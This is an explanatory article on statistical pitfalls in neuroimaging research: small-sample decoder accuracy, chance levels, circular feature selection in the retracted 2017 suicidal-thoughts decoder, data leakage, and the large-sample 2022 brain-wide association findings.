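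That verdict is too harsh. Half of the 16 Bayes factors against a correlation were below 3. The replication was also small, which was the weakness it was meant to expose. If the original values had been exactly right, an ordinary one-sided test on 35 students would have detected a correlation of .35 about two times in three, and one of .15 only about one time in five. The three correlations with control of attention were almost the same size as before but still counted as failures. Boekel and colleagues noted the similarity and thought more data might confirm these effects. All 17 tests also used the same 36 students, so any peculiarity of that group could have affected several results.

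*Corrigendum to "A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations"* (2017) later reported a mistake in the team's own work. According to NITRC's *3T MRI data set on structural brain-behavior correlations*, the archive page for the data, the mistake was in the processing of the diffusion scans, which measure white matter. The table's figures for those five effects, including the fall from .93 to .03, are therefore not safe to cite. The other 12 correlations averaged .28 in the original studies and .11 in the replication, counting those in the wrong direction as negative. This drop would be expected if many of the relations were real but exaggerated, although there were too few students to rule out that some were absent.

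*Empirical examination of the replicability of associations*, a follow-up with two large independent samples, supports the same conclusion. The places where brain structure correlated with behaviour in one sample seldom overlapped with those in another. The direction of the correlations agreed more often, which suggests real effects that were too weak for the studies to detect reliably.

### The error bars on a decoder's accuracy

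Testing a decoder on held-out people removes the bias from fitting, but its score still varies by chance, and varies more when fewer people are tested. If a decoder's true accuracy is 75% and a team tests it on 30 people, the score will fall between 60% and 87% nine times out of ten. With 100 people, the range is 68% to 82%.

These are best-case figures because they assume independent answers and a fixed decoder. In cross-validation, the decoder varies with the people in the training data. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, used simulations and real brain data and found wider margins of about 15 percentage points either way for 30 observations, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. A diagnostic decoder that scores 70% on 30 patients and controls might have a true accuracy anywhere from 55% to 85%. Researchers often miss this because they judge precision by how much the score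 varies from fold to fold. The folds overlap, so this makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Scores from small samples were imprecise in a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers scored each entry on two groups, one of 30 people and one of 28, and an entry's two scores could easily differ by 15 points.

Imprecise scores also make it easier for researchers to mislead themselves. Varoquaux took one volunteer's scans from a study of faces and places, and swapped the labels in every second session so that no decoder should beat 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis, changing details such as the amount of smoothing. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best variant reached 71% with only four. Trying every variant and reporting the best would be circular, but a researcher who happened to choose that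 variant first would get the same 71% without any circular step.

### Why beating 50% is not enough

A decoder that only guesses scores 50% on average, but in a small sample it can score far from that. Many studies still treated any score clearly above 50% as a success. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 sets of random numbers, gave them arbitrary labels and ran standard cross-validated decoders on them. With small samples, some scores reached 70% or more. Changing the type of decoder or the number of folds did not help, and repeating the cross-validation 20 times barely helped. Real recordings of brain activity from before a stimulus appeared gave similarly high scores, although they could not contain information about the stimulus.

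The probability that guessing gets at least k of n answers right, with two equally likely options, is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. Suppose a decoder labels 14 of 20 trials correctly, which is 70%:

- There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers.
- The number with 14 or more right is 38,760 + 15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 60,460.
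- Dividing gives P = .058, which just misses significance at 0.05.

With 20 trials, 14 correct answers (70%) are not enough for significance, but 15 (75%) are, with P = .021. With 100 trials, 59 correct answers are enough, and with 500 trials, 269 (53.8%) are enough. Combrisson and Jerbi published a table of such cut-offs. A score has to exceed the cut-off to be significant, so the table lists 70% for 20 trials.

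The formula assumes independent answers, so it can be too lenient for cross-validated scores. A permutation test avoids this assumption. Researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis many times to see what scores it gives when there is nothing to find. If the real score is higher than all 99 shuffled scores, p is .01. In Combrisson and Jerbi's simulations, permutation tests gave slightly stricter cut-offs than the formula. From a rough literature search, Varoquaux estimated that only about 15% of fMRI decoding studies used them.

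A proper significance test reduces false positives, but the significant results from small samples still tend to overstate the effect, a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose a decoder with a true accuracy of 60% is tested on 40 new people. It needs 26 correct answers (65%) to reach significance, and will get them about 32% of the time. The significant scores average 69%, so the decoder's advantage over guessing looks almost twice as large as it is. If 20 laboratories each tested a decoder with a true accuracy of 50% on 20 trials, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of them scored 70% or better.

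Published accuracies fit this account. Varoquaux combined several reviews, covering 642 studies with a median of 89 observations, and found that reported accuracy generally fell as samples grew. Accuracy might really be higher in small studies, since it is easier to recruit similar patients and scan them all on one machine. Few researchers have tested that explanation directly, but Abraham and colleagues did, and found that pooling data from several sites improved the prediction of autism.

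## 2017–2023: a decoder of suicidal thoughts and its retraction

In October 2017, Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University, David Brent of the University of Pittsburgh and five colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a decoder could use brain scans to tell young adults with suicidal thoughts from healthy volunteers with 91% accuracy. They wanted a measure that did not rely on self-report, because nearly 80% of patients who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts at their last contact with a mental health professional. A university announcement, Rea's *CMU, Pitt Brain Imaging Science Identifies Individuals With Suicidal Thoughts* (2017), called the approach "innovative and promising" and now carries a notice that the study has been retracted.

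The main analysis included only 34 people, so the accuracy had a wide margin of error. The more serious problem was that the selection of the decoder's inputs involved a circular step.

### Thirty words in the scanner

The researchers scanned 79 young adults, of whom 38 had current suicidal thoughts and 41 were healthy controls with no personal or family history of psychiatric disorder. Each person saw 30 words in the scanner: ten related to suicide, such as "death" and "funeral", ten positive ones, such as "carefree", and ten negative ones, such as "cruelty". Each word appeared six times, for three seconds each time, and the volunteer thought about its meaning.

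The main analysis left out more than half of these people. The researchers first tested how well they could tell from each person's scans which word that person was thinking about, and excluded anyone whose results were too poor. They attributed the poor results to head movement and wandering attention. Seventeen people with suicidal thoughts and 20 controls remained, and the researchers dropped three controls at random to make the groups equal.

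The decoder received 30 numbers per person, the average activity for each of six words in each of five brain regions. To test it, the researchers trained it on 33 people, had it label the 34th, and repeated this until it had labelled everyone. It correctly labelled 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 controls. A similar decoder separated the nine people who had attempted suicide from the eight who had not, with one mistake.

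The researchers also compared each person's response to the six words with activity patterns that other volunteers had produced for sadness, shame, anger and pride. They concluded that "death" evoked more shame in people with suicidal thoughts, and a decoder that used these emotion scores was 85% accurate. Their archive held patterns for nine emotions, and they reported picking these four because the combination gave the highest accuracy, though they also cited earlier research linking most of the four to suicide. There are 126 ways to pick four emotions from nine, so choosing the most accurate combination probably inflated the 85% figure.

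### Choosing the words and regions

The researchers had picked the six words from 30 and the five regions from about 25. They chose the words with a stepwise search, which starts with the single word that best separates the two groups and keeps adding whichever word helps most until another word lowers the accuracy. They chose the regions in a similar way.

Timothy Verstynen, also of Carnegie Mellon, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania noticed that this search appeared to have used data from all 34 people. If so, the search had already used data from the person left out in each round to help choose the words and regions, as in the 2009 demonstration where a decoder succeeded on random numbers.

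The number of ways to choose six words from 30 is

C(30, 6) = 30! / (6! × 24!) = 593,775

A stepwise search tries very few of the possible sets of words. To select six words, it tests 30 single words, then 29 additions to the winner, then 28, and so on, for a total of 189 sets including the last round, in which no addition helps. With only 34 people, that is still enough to produce a high accuracy by chance. If 189 decoders all guessed at random, the best of them would typically get about 25 of the 34 people right, or 74%. A stepwise search can reach a higher accuracy because each round starts from the previous round's winner, and the researchers also searched over brain regions.

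Verstynen and Kording reanalysed the data with and without these choices:

| Words | Regions | Accuracy | People labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 chosen | 5 chosen | 91% | 31 of 34 |
| 6 chosen | all, about 25 | 65% | 22 of 34 |
| all 30 | 5 chosen | 59% | 20 of 34 |
| all 30 | all, about 25 | 41% | 14 of 34 |

The 65% and 59% accuracies may still be inflated, because each analysis kept one of the two choices. Even so, neither is significant at the 0.05 level, since guessing would get 65% (22 of 34) or more right about 6% of the time.

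The reanalysis removes the evidence for 91% accuracy, but there may still be a weaker difference in how the two groups think about death. The decoder could score 41% despite such a difference, because including every word and region gives it some 750 numbers per person. If only a few of those numbers differ weakly between the groups, noise in the rest could easily hide the difference.

### How a decoder can do worse than guessing

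A decoder with no information should get about half its answers right, so 41% (14 of 34) looks strange. This could be luck, since guessing gets 14 or fewer right about one time in five.

Leaving out one person at a time also lowers the score. With two groups of 17, removing one person leaves 16 in that person's group and 17 in the other. A decoder that had learned only to pick the larger group would score 0%.

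Something similar happens with averages. Suppose activity in some region averages exactly 10 in both groups, and a decoder assigns each person to the group with the nearer average. If one person with suicidal thoughts has a value of 14, leaving that person out lowers the group's average to 10 − 4/16 = 9.75, while the controls' average stays at 10. The decoder therefore classifies this person as a control, and it likewise misclassifies everyone else whose value is not exactly 10.

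In real data the two averages also differ by chance. This difference hides most of the effect when there are few measurements, but the effect builds up over many. With 750 independent measurements of pure noise, a decoder of this kind would average about 44% accuracy. Leaving out one person from each group at a time keeps the training groups equal in size and removes the bias.

### Nested cross-validation

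Just and colleagues had also run an apparently stricter check, in which they left out about half of each group and trained on the rest. Accuracy averaged 76% over 1,000 random splits. But they did not report repeating the search for words and regions in each split. Unless they did, this check has the same leak, however many people it leaves out.

The correct procedure makes every choice inside the training data, with a second cross-validation nested in the first. Suppose that a study has 20 people in each group:

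1. Divide the 40 people into five sets of eight, with four people from each group in every set. Put set 1 away.
2. Divide the other 32 people into four inner sets of eight. For each candidate combination of words, regions and settings, train a decoder on three inner sets and test it on the fourth. Rotate until each inner set has served as the test, and average the four scores.
3. Keep the combination with the best average. Do not report that average, because it is the highest of many noisy scores.
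4. Train a new decoder with the winning combination on all 32 people, and have it label the eight people in set 1.
5. Start again with set 2 put away, then sets 3, 4 and 5, and choose the words and regions afresh each time.
6. Count the correct labels among all 40 people.

The five rounds will often select different words, so the final score measures how well the whole procedure performs, including the search for words, rather than how well one list does. If the lists have little in common, there is no good reason to base a theory on "carefree" or "praise". Rescaling should also use only the training data, and a permutation test has to repeat all six steps.

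Nested cross-validation still fails if researchers look at the final score, change the list of candidates and try again, because they have then used everyone's data to make a choice outside both loops.

### The warnings and the retraction

Reviewers had warned the journal about the paper before it was published. Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023) draws on records of the peer review. One reviewer objected that the main analysis rested on 34 "cherry-picked" participants out of 79. Another worried that "some liberties are being taken" to improve the results and asked for a replication in a new sample. In July 2017 the chief editor rejected the manuscript but offered to consider a revision that included such a replication. Three months later the journal published the paper without one. The records contain no reason for the decision, and the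 journal declined to give one.

The researchers tested the decoder on the 21 people with suicidal thoughts whom they had excluded for poor scans, rather than on new volunteers. They reported 87% accuracy and called the result a replication. That figure combines 17 correct labels out of 21 for the people with suicidal thoughts with 16 out of 17 for the controls, who were the same 17 as before. The only new test cases were therefore the 21 people with suicidal thoughts, and a decoder that labelled every poor scan as suicidal would have got all of them right. Testing the 24 excluded controls could have ruled this out, but the researchers did not include them, as Dukart, Weis and colleagues (2021) noted in *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry*.

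The second decoder, for past suicide attempts, correctly classified 13 of the same 21 people. The paper reported this as significant (p < .04), although random guessing does at least as well about 19% of the time.

Dukart and colleagues also varied six settings in the published code, such as the starting number of voxels and the minimum cluster size. Another was whether to keep a cluster that the researchers had copied by hand for a single control. In every case, the original choice gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered it substantially. According to the paper and the code, nobody had searched for the best values. Six optimal choices would be very unlikely by chance, though accuracy may have dropped partly because the words and regions had already been tuned with those settings.

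Verstynen and Kording's critique took longer to have an effect. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), the authors heard about the possible leak in April 2020, and the journal received the critique that summer. The two critics didn't learn that the journal would publish it until January 2023. The authors confirmed the flaw while revising their reply, and withdrew the paper in April. In their *Retraction Note*, Just, Pan and colleagues (2023) said that the accuracy was too high "because the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset".

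Just told Retraction Watch that the error had "overestimated the strength of the main finding", but that the main effect was "present and clearly reliable". He said the group was preparing a paper with corrected results. By then the original findings had helped Just and Brent win a $3.8 million grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health for a larger study.

### The larger study

In March 2026 the group published a new study of 89 young adults with suicidal thoughts and 65 healthy ones, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026), in *How "mindreading" AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*, reports that the decoder was about 57 to 61% accurate. The researchers had excluded another 77 people, a third of the original participants, because their minds wandered during the task.

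The decoder's advantage over a 50% guess had shrunk from 41 percentage points to between 7 and 11. Labelling all 154 people as having suicidal thoughts would be right 58% of the time, so the new score is clearly better than this rule only if it was calculated with equal weight for both groups.

In the new study, only the suicide-related words separated the groups, while the positive and negative words did no better than chance. But five of the six words chosen in 2017 ("cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise") were positive or negative. This would make sense if noise had made most of those words seem to separate the groups in the earlier search. The sixth was "death", and the new decoder still worked when the researchers restricted it to "death" and "funeral". That supports Just's statement that some effect remains, though it is much weaker and narrower than the one in the retracted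 paper.

Marcel Just told Dolan that the method might be able to detect an unusual link between death and the self in people who do not disclose their thoughts. The 2017 study could not test this, because its participants had already told the researchers about their suicidal thoughts. They were also far more depressed than the controls, averaging 12.2 on a questionnaire compared with 0.5, so a decoder might have picked up depression instead. The researchers had adjusted for depression and other differences and got an even higher accuracy, 94%, but they still used the selected words and regions.

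### What 91% would mean in screening

Even a decoder that really had the accuracy reported in 2017 would raise many false alarms in a general population. It would detect 15 of every 17 people with suicidal thoughts (a sensitivity of 88.2%) and correctly clear 16 of every 17 people without them (a specificity of 94.1%). Half the people in the study had suicidal thoughts, so 15 of the 16 people the decoder flagged (94%) were true cases.

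Such thoughts are much less common outside a study like this. *Brain signatures in children who contemplate suicide*, for example, found that 2.0% of a large sample of nine- and ten-year-olds had had them in the previous two weeks. If researchers screened 10,000 people at a prevalence of 2%:

- 200 people would have suicidal thoughts. The decoder would flag about 176 of them and miss 24.
- 9,800 people would not. The decoder would flag one in 17 of them, or about 576.
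- Of the 752 people flagged, 176 would be true cases, which is 23%.

In the general population, where 2% of people have suicidal thoughts, more than three in four of the people the decoder flagged would not have them. The decoder would be more useful in a clinic where one patient in five had suicidal thoughts, because about 79% of the patients it flagged would have them. If it correctly classified only 60% of people with suicidal thoughts and 60% of people without them, roughly the level of the 2026 study, about 3% of the people it flagged in the general population would have suicidal thoughts, only slightly above the 2% base rate.

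### How much other leaks matter

Selecting features on all the data is one of eight kinds of leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 review. Researchers may also have no separate test set, or preprocess the training and test data together. The same person may appear in both sets, or people in one set may be related to people in the other. A model may train on data from after the events it is supposed to predict, or researchers may test it on people unlike those their claim is about.

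The remaining kind is a feature that reveals the label being predicted. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (2026), autism studies that add questionnaire data to brain scans report accuracies of 95 to 100%, while the first multi-site analysis of scans reached about 60%. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, so a questionnaire about behaviour may contain much of the information used to make the diagnosis.

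*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of affected papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's review as 329, rather than 294. It also cites a review of brain-based prediction in which ten of 57 studies (about 18%) may have had one kind of leakage, which comes from reducing the whole dataset to fewer features before splitting it.

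To measure the damage, Rosenblatt and colleagues introduced leaks on purpose. They used scans of people at rest from four large datasets and calculated how closely activity in each pair of 268 brain regions rose and fell together, which gives 35,778 connections per person. From the 5% of connections most useful for prediction, a model estimated a person's age, score on a reasoning test or level of attention problems. The researchers measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values. In a dataset of several hundred children and young people, the results were:

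| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leakage | .01 | .30 | .80 |
| Change from selecting connections on all the data | +.47 | +.17 | +.03 |
| Change from duplicating 20% of the people | +.28 | +.14 | +.04 |
| Change from splitting families between training and test data | +.02 | .00 | .00 |
| Change from adjusting for other variables on all the data | −.06 | −.09 | −.02 |

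Using all the data to correct for differences between scanning sites changed the correlations by .01 at most. Splitting families had little effect, partly because most participants had no relatives in the dataset. In a sample of only twins, it raised the correlations by .02 to .04.

Selecting features on all the data inflated performance most where prediction was weakest. A model that could not predict attention problems appeared to predict them with a correlation of .48, while the prediction of age, which already worked well, hardly changed. The leakage also changed which connections seemed to matter. Across the datasets, the weights in the leaky models had correlations of only .39 to .72 with those in the models without leakage, so a researcher who used the leaky weights to explain attention problems could easily point to the wrong parts of the brain.

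The damage was also harder to predict in small samples. With 100 people from the largest dataset, splitting families changed the correlation for reasoning by −.34 to +.25 in a single run, compared with −.12 to +.13 with 400 people. Selecting features on all the data did the least harm in that dataset when the researchers used all of its nearly 8,000 children. In a sample that large, the connections that look most useful are probably much the same whichever children the researchers leave out.

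## 2022: what 50,000 brain scans showed about effect sizes

Scott Marek, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, found a significant correlation between brain scans and cognitive ability in 1,000 children. When he and his colleagues ran the same analysis on another 1,000 children, the correlation did not appear. He had thought that a thousand people "should have been plenty big enough", he told Bhandari (2022), in *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*. To find out why the analysis had failed to replicate, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured how the results of such studies change with the number of people scanned. Nichols, who had defended the field in 2009, was a co-author.

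The 2022 paper examined brain-wide association studies (BWAS), which relate ordinary differences between people in brain structure or function to differences in their cognition or psychiatric symptoms. Vul and colleagues had criticised correlations from studies of much the same design. Scanning cost around $1,000 an hour, so most laboratories could afford only small samples. In September 2021, the median study on OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain scans, had 23 participants.

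### The data and the method

By then, three large projects had made their scans available to other researchers:

| Project | People | Age | Scanning at rest, per person | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes | several types, 21 US sites |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes | one |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes | one type |

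That makes 48,809 people, which the paper rounds to 50,000. UK Biobank, the largest project, reached 100,000 scanned volunteers in July 2025.

Most of the results come from the ABCD children. For each child, the researchers measured the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 59,412 points. They also measured resting-state functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together while the child is at rest. Pairing 394 regions gives 394 × 393 / 2 = 77,421 connections. The researchers repeated the analysis with averages over larger areas and whole networks.

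They correlated these brain measures with 41 others. These included scores from the NIH Toolbox, a set of short cognitive tests, and the Child Behavior Checklist, a questionnaire about emotional and behavioural problems. The rest were demographic and physical measures such as age and body mass index. The paper focuses on the total scores from the Toolbox and the checklist, which it calls cognitive ability and psychopathology.

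Head movement can create false differences in connectivity, so the researchers kept only the 3,928 children with at least eight minutes of nearly motionless scanning. A looser limit that kept 9,753 children gave correlations of similar size, so the strict selection does not explain the results.

They then simulated many laboratories studying the same question. They drew 25 of the 3,928 children at random, calculated a correlation and put the children back, repeating this until they had 1,000 correlations. They did the same for 15 larger sample sizes. The spread of the 1,000 correlations at each size shows how much laboratories would disagree by chance alone. To test replication, they split the children into halves of 1,964, matched on characteristics such as age, sex and family income, and kept siblings in the same half.

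### How weak the correlations were

Across all the brain and behavioural measures, the median absolute correlation was .01. The strongest 1% were above .06, and the strongest correlation that also appeared in the second half of the data was .16. A correlation of .16 accounts for 2.6% of the variation between people, and one of .06 for less than 0.4%.

The median of .01 is not evidence of a typical effect, because noise in a sample of 3,928 people would produce a median of about .01 even if every true correlation were zero. But the cutoff for the strongest 1% was higher than the .04 or so that noise alone would produce, so some of the correlations at the top must be real.

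Correlations were stronger for connectivity than for cortical thickness, and stronger for cognitive tests than for mental health questionnaires. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* is a review that uses the same 3,928 children as a benchmark. It puts the highest correlations with mental health symptoms at about .10, which means they explain about 1% of the variation. The strongest tenth of the correlations were spread across many parts of the cortex, as Yarkoni had suspected in 2009.

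Some of these small correlations may reflect children's circumstances. When Marek and colleagues adjusted for family income, parents' marital status, race and several other variables, the strongest 1% of correlations fell by .014 on average.

Adding scans from three tasks to the ABCD data did not change the range of correlations, even though scans at rest, when the person has nothing to do, might seem a poor way to study cognition or emotion. The researchers also correlated 86 task contrasts with 39 behavioural measures in 844 people from the Human Connectome Project, and the correlations were about as strong as those for connectivity at rest.

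During a working memory task, activity in a network involved in attention had a correlation of .34 with cognitive ability, compared with .11 for the same network at rest. But people with higher cognitive ability also did the task more accurately (r = .54), so the activity may have reflected how well they were doing at that moment. Once the researchers removed the part of cognitive ability that task accuracy could predict, the correlation fell to .14. This adjustment may remove too much, because working memory is part of cognitive ability.

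Marek told Bhandari that the correlations of .8 in the literature should have looked wrong from the start, since even height and weight correlate at only about .4. He exaggerated when he added that nothing in nature has an effect size of .8. Scores from two sittings of a good test often correlate above .8, though both scores are measures of the same thing.

### What smaller studies would have found

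With 25 people, the 99% interval around a correlation was plus or minus .52. A study of that size could therefore report a correlation of .5 or −.5 when the true value is close to zero. In the paper's example, two samples of 25 children gave significant correlations in opposite directions for the same brain network and the same score. The researchers picked these samples from the most extreme of 1,000, so they are not typical. Correlations varied just as much between samples from a single site, so mixing scanners did not cause the variation.

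Even with 1,000 people, a study missed at least 75% of the associations that were significant in the full sample. Half of the associations it did detect appeared at least twice as strong as in the full sample.

The researchers counted an association as replicated if it was significant in two separate samples of the same size and had the same sign in both. At a threshold of 0.05, only about 5% of associations replicated with fewer than 500 people, and 25% did with 1,964. If an association is noise, a second sample will give a significant result in the same direction 2.5% of the time, so 5% is hardly better than chance.

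These failures do not prove that the original associations were false. If a true correlation is .06, a laboratory that tests it in 500 new people will get a significant result in the right direction only about 27% of the time.

Comparing the halves also measures the winner's curse directly. The correlations that ranked in the top 1% in one half of the children were .07 weaker on average in the other half, a fall of 78%. The researchers chose these correlations for being high, as in the circular analyses of the 2000s, but then measured them again in different children. Even with almost 2,000 children, most of the apparent strength of the highest correlations came from selection.

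### Why a stricter threshold selects worse estimates

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, a study needs about 2,200 people if it uses a significance threshold of 0.05 with no correction for multiple tests. With a full Bonferroni correction, it needs 9,500.

The Bonferroni correction causes a problem in studies with too few people. The figures here use the standard approximation for correlations and assume that the true correlation is .06 and that many laboratories each scan 1,000 people. Correcting for 77,421 connections sets the significance threshold at 0.05 / 77,421, or about 0.00000065.

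| Limit on p | Correlation needed to pass | Laboratories that detect the effect | Average correlation they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | .062 | 47% | .086 |
| 0.001 | .104 | 8% | .118 |
| 0.00000065 | .156 | 0.1% | .165 |

As the limit gets stricter, fewer laboratories detect the effect, and those that do have the samples that exaggerate it most. With the full correction, the average reported correlation is almost three times the true value. The result is also less likely to replicate. A second laboratory that applies the same limit to 1,000 new people has the same chance of detecting the effect as the first, and that chance falls from 47% to 0.1%.

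Marek and colleagues called this a paradox, because researchers correct for multiple tests to make their findings more trustworthy. The correction reduces false positives, but if true effects are weak and samples are small, it also removes nearly all true positives, and the few that remain have badly inflated estimates. Journals favour those estimates because they are significant, and other researchers use them to plan new studies. Researchers who trusted the .165 correlation would calculate that they needed 286 people for 80% power. With a true correlation of .06, their actual power would be about 17%.

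The fall in replication depends partly on how the paper defines replication. The second sample had to meet the same significance threshold as the first, which makes sense if both laboratories search the whole brain. But a second laboratory that tests only the connection reported by the first is running a single test and can fairly use a threshold of 0.05. It would then succeed 47% of the time, however strict the first laboratory had been. Paul Thompson, who leads a consortium that pools brain scans, wrote in Alzforum's *Like GWAS, BWAS Need Thousands of Participants* that finding many of the genetic risks for Alzheimer's disease took thousands of people, but verifying them took far fewer. The first laboratory's estimate is still inflated under either definition.

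Dropping the correction for multiple comparisons is a poor solution. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a search of 77,421 connections would produce about 3,900 significant results even if no true relation existed. Marek and colleagues also found that looser thresholds produced more correlations with the wrong sign. Only a larger sample reduces false positives, missed effects and inflation at the same time.

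### Combining many brain features

Thousands of brain connections together might be much more informative than any single connection. To test this, the researchers used two kinds of multivariate model. Support vector regression predicts one score, such as cognitive ability, from a weighted sum of brain features. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted combination of brain features and the weighted combination of several behavioural scores that correlate most strongly with each other.

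They fitted each model on half of the children and tested it on the other half. Before fitting, they condensed the brain features into a smaller number of components, which are patterns of features that vary together across people. They derived the components from the first half alone and applied them to the second, which avoided the leak of test data that had undermined many earlier decoders.

The predictions had an average correlation of .46 with the real scores in the half used for fitting and .17 in the other half, which is 63% lower. The models therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation between people, rather than the 21% implied by the first correlation. The weights also changed from sample to sample, even with about 2,000 people, so they are a poor guide to which parts of the brain matter.

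The best result was a correlation of .39 between resting connectivity and crystallized intelligence, which covers acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. This correlation accounts for 15% of the variation, compared with 2.6% for the best single feature. Combining features helped, but mostly for the scores that single features already predicted best. Across the 41 measures, the strength of the single-feature correlations correlated at .79 with the accuracy of the regression models.

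The researchers also tried training the regression on only the 5,000 to 15,000 features that correlated most strongly with the score in the training half. This predicted new children's scores less accurately than training on the components did. If the information were concentrated in a few strongly related places, selecting those places should have worked better.

In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argued that multivariate models do not always need thousands of people.

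### How much unreliable measurement explains

Noise in either measure lowers an observed correlation, so the true correlations could be stronger than the observed ones. The formula that Vul and colleagues used in 2009 can also be rearranged to estimate what a weak correlation would have been with perfect measurement.

Marek and colleagues gave reliabilities of .90 for the Toolbox score and .48 for connectivity in the ABCD data. The strongest replicated correlation of .16 then becomes

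.16 / √(.48 × .90) ≈ .24

and a correlation of .06 becomes .09. Perfect measurement would make these correlations about half as strong again, but .24 still accounts for only 6% of the variation.

The results for cortical thickness are stronger evidence that noise is not the main cause of the small correlations. Thickness has a reliability above .96, and the checklist of children's problems has a reported reliability of .94. By the formula, the observed correlation between them should be about 95% of the true one. Yet thickness gave weaker correlations than the much noisier connectivity measure, and psychopathology gave weaker ones than cognitive ability, so the relations themselves must be weak.

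A comparison between the three projects is less conclusive. Connectivity had a reliability of .79 in the Human Connectome Project, which scanned each person for an hour, and .39 in UK Biobank, which scanned each person for six minutes. In samples of 900 people from each project, the strongest 1% of correlations with cognitive ability began at .12 in the Human Connectome Project, .11 in ABCD and .09 in UK Biobank. The researchers considered these values similar. But with 900 people, noise alone would put the strongest 1% above about .09, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of longer scans.

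The behavioural scores may also be less reliable than the paper assumed. The .94 for the checklist comes from its manual, and Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) note in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* that test manuals tend to report higher reliabilities than are found in large datasets. They estimated a median reliability of .63 for 36 behavioural measures in the Human Connectome Project and .54 for 17 in UK Biobank. If the Toolbox score's reliability were .6 instead of .90, the corrected correlation in the calculation above would be .30 instead of .24.

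Gell and colleagues also measured directly how much unreliable scores weaken predictions. In 550 adults, a model of brain connectivity explained 23% of the variation in a cognitive score with a reliability of about .9. When they added random noise to the score until its reliability was about .6, the model explained 12%. Better tests could therefore improve predictions a great deal, but even with the more reliable score, the model left more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

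### Research outside the conclusion

Marek and colleagues limited their conclusion to correlations across people. They exempted studies that map how the brain is generally organised, because averaging 25 people is enough to show what most brains have in common. Tervo-Clemmens said in Neuroscience News' *How Not to Use Brain Scans in Neuroscience* that 10 to 20 people are sometimes enough. Researchers can also map one person's brain precisely by scanning that person many times.

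Studies of brain injuries and of treatments such as medication or brain stimulation are exempt because they often involve large effects. So are within-person designs, which compare the same person at different times or during different tasks. Stable differences between people cannot obscure such a comparison. For example, studies with small samples found brain regions that respond especially strongly to faces, and other researchers have replicated the finding.

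Later evidence supports this distinction. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* compares effects using d, the size of a difference divided by its standard deviation. Nearly a quarter of the changes in connectivity when people performed a task exceeded a d of 0.2, conventionally a small effect, compared with fewer than 1% of associations between the brain and psychological traits. But a within-person design does not guarantee a large effect. According to *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, some task activations may be no stronger than the correlations between brain activity and physical traits.

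The requirement for thousands of people therefore applies to the early-2000s correlations with distress, empathy or anxiety, which compared different people, but not to the 2007 decoder of intentions by Haynes and colleagues, which compared patterns from the same person's brain.

Studies of diseases that visibly damage the brain also need fewer participants. Andre Altmann of University College London told Alzforum that studies of fewer than 100 people had reliably mapped where the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Michael Weiner of the University of California, San Francisco, cautioned that large samples do not necessarily represent the population. People who volunteer for scanning tend to be wealthier, and adding more volunteers like them will not make a sample more representative.

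### The comparison with genetics

Genetics had been through a similar crisis. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers picked a few "candidate genes" that seemed likely to affect a trait. For depression, these included genes involved in the brain chemical serotonin. Researchers tested candidate genes in samples of a few hundred people and often reported strong effects, many of which failed to replicate. When researchers later tested 18 popular candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people, they found no clear evidence linking any of them to the condition. As a group, the candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

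Genome-wide association studies replaced this approach. They test variants across the whole genome, apply a very strict threshold and make up for the lost power with very large samples. *The Genome-Wide Study of Human Social Behavior and Its Application in Sociology* describes how this worked for years of education. A study of about 126,000 people found three variants, one of nearly 300,000 found 74, and one of 1.1 million found 1,274. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) later analysed three million people in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*. For depression, *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* included 688,808 people with the condition and more than four million without it.

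Marek and colleagues expected brain imaging to need fewer people than genetics, because its correlations, though weak, are stronger than those of single genetic variants. They recommended that funders require researchers to share their scans, and that journals require papers to report effect sizes both in the sample used to fit the model and in new people. Sharing matters because scanning 9,500 people for an hour each would cost about $9.5 million, far more than most laboratories can afford. Nico Dosenbach, a senior author, told Bhandari that pooling many small studies would probably give roughly the right answer, as long as the pool included their tiny and non-significant results.

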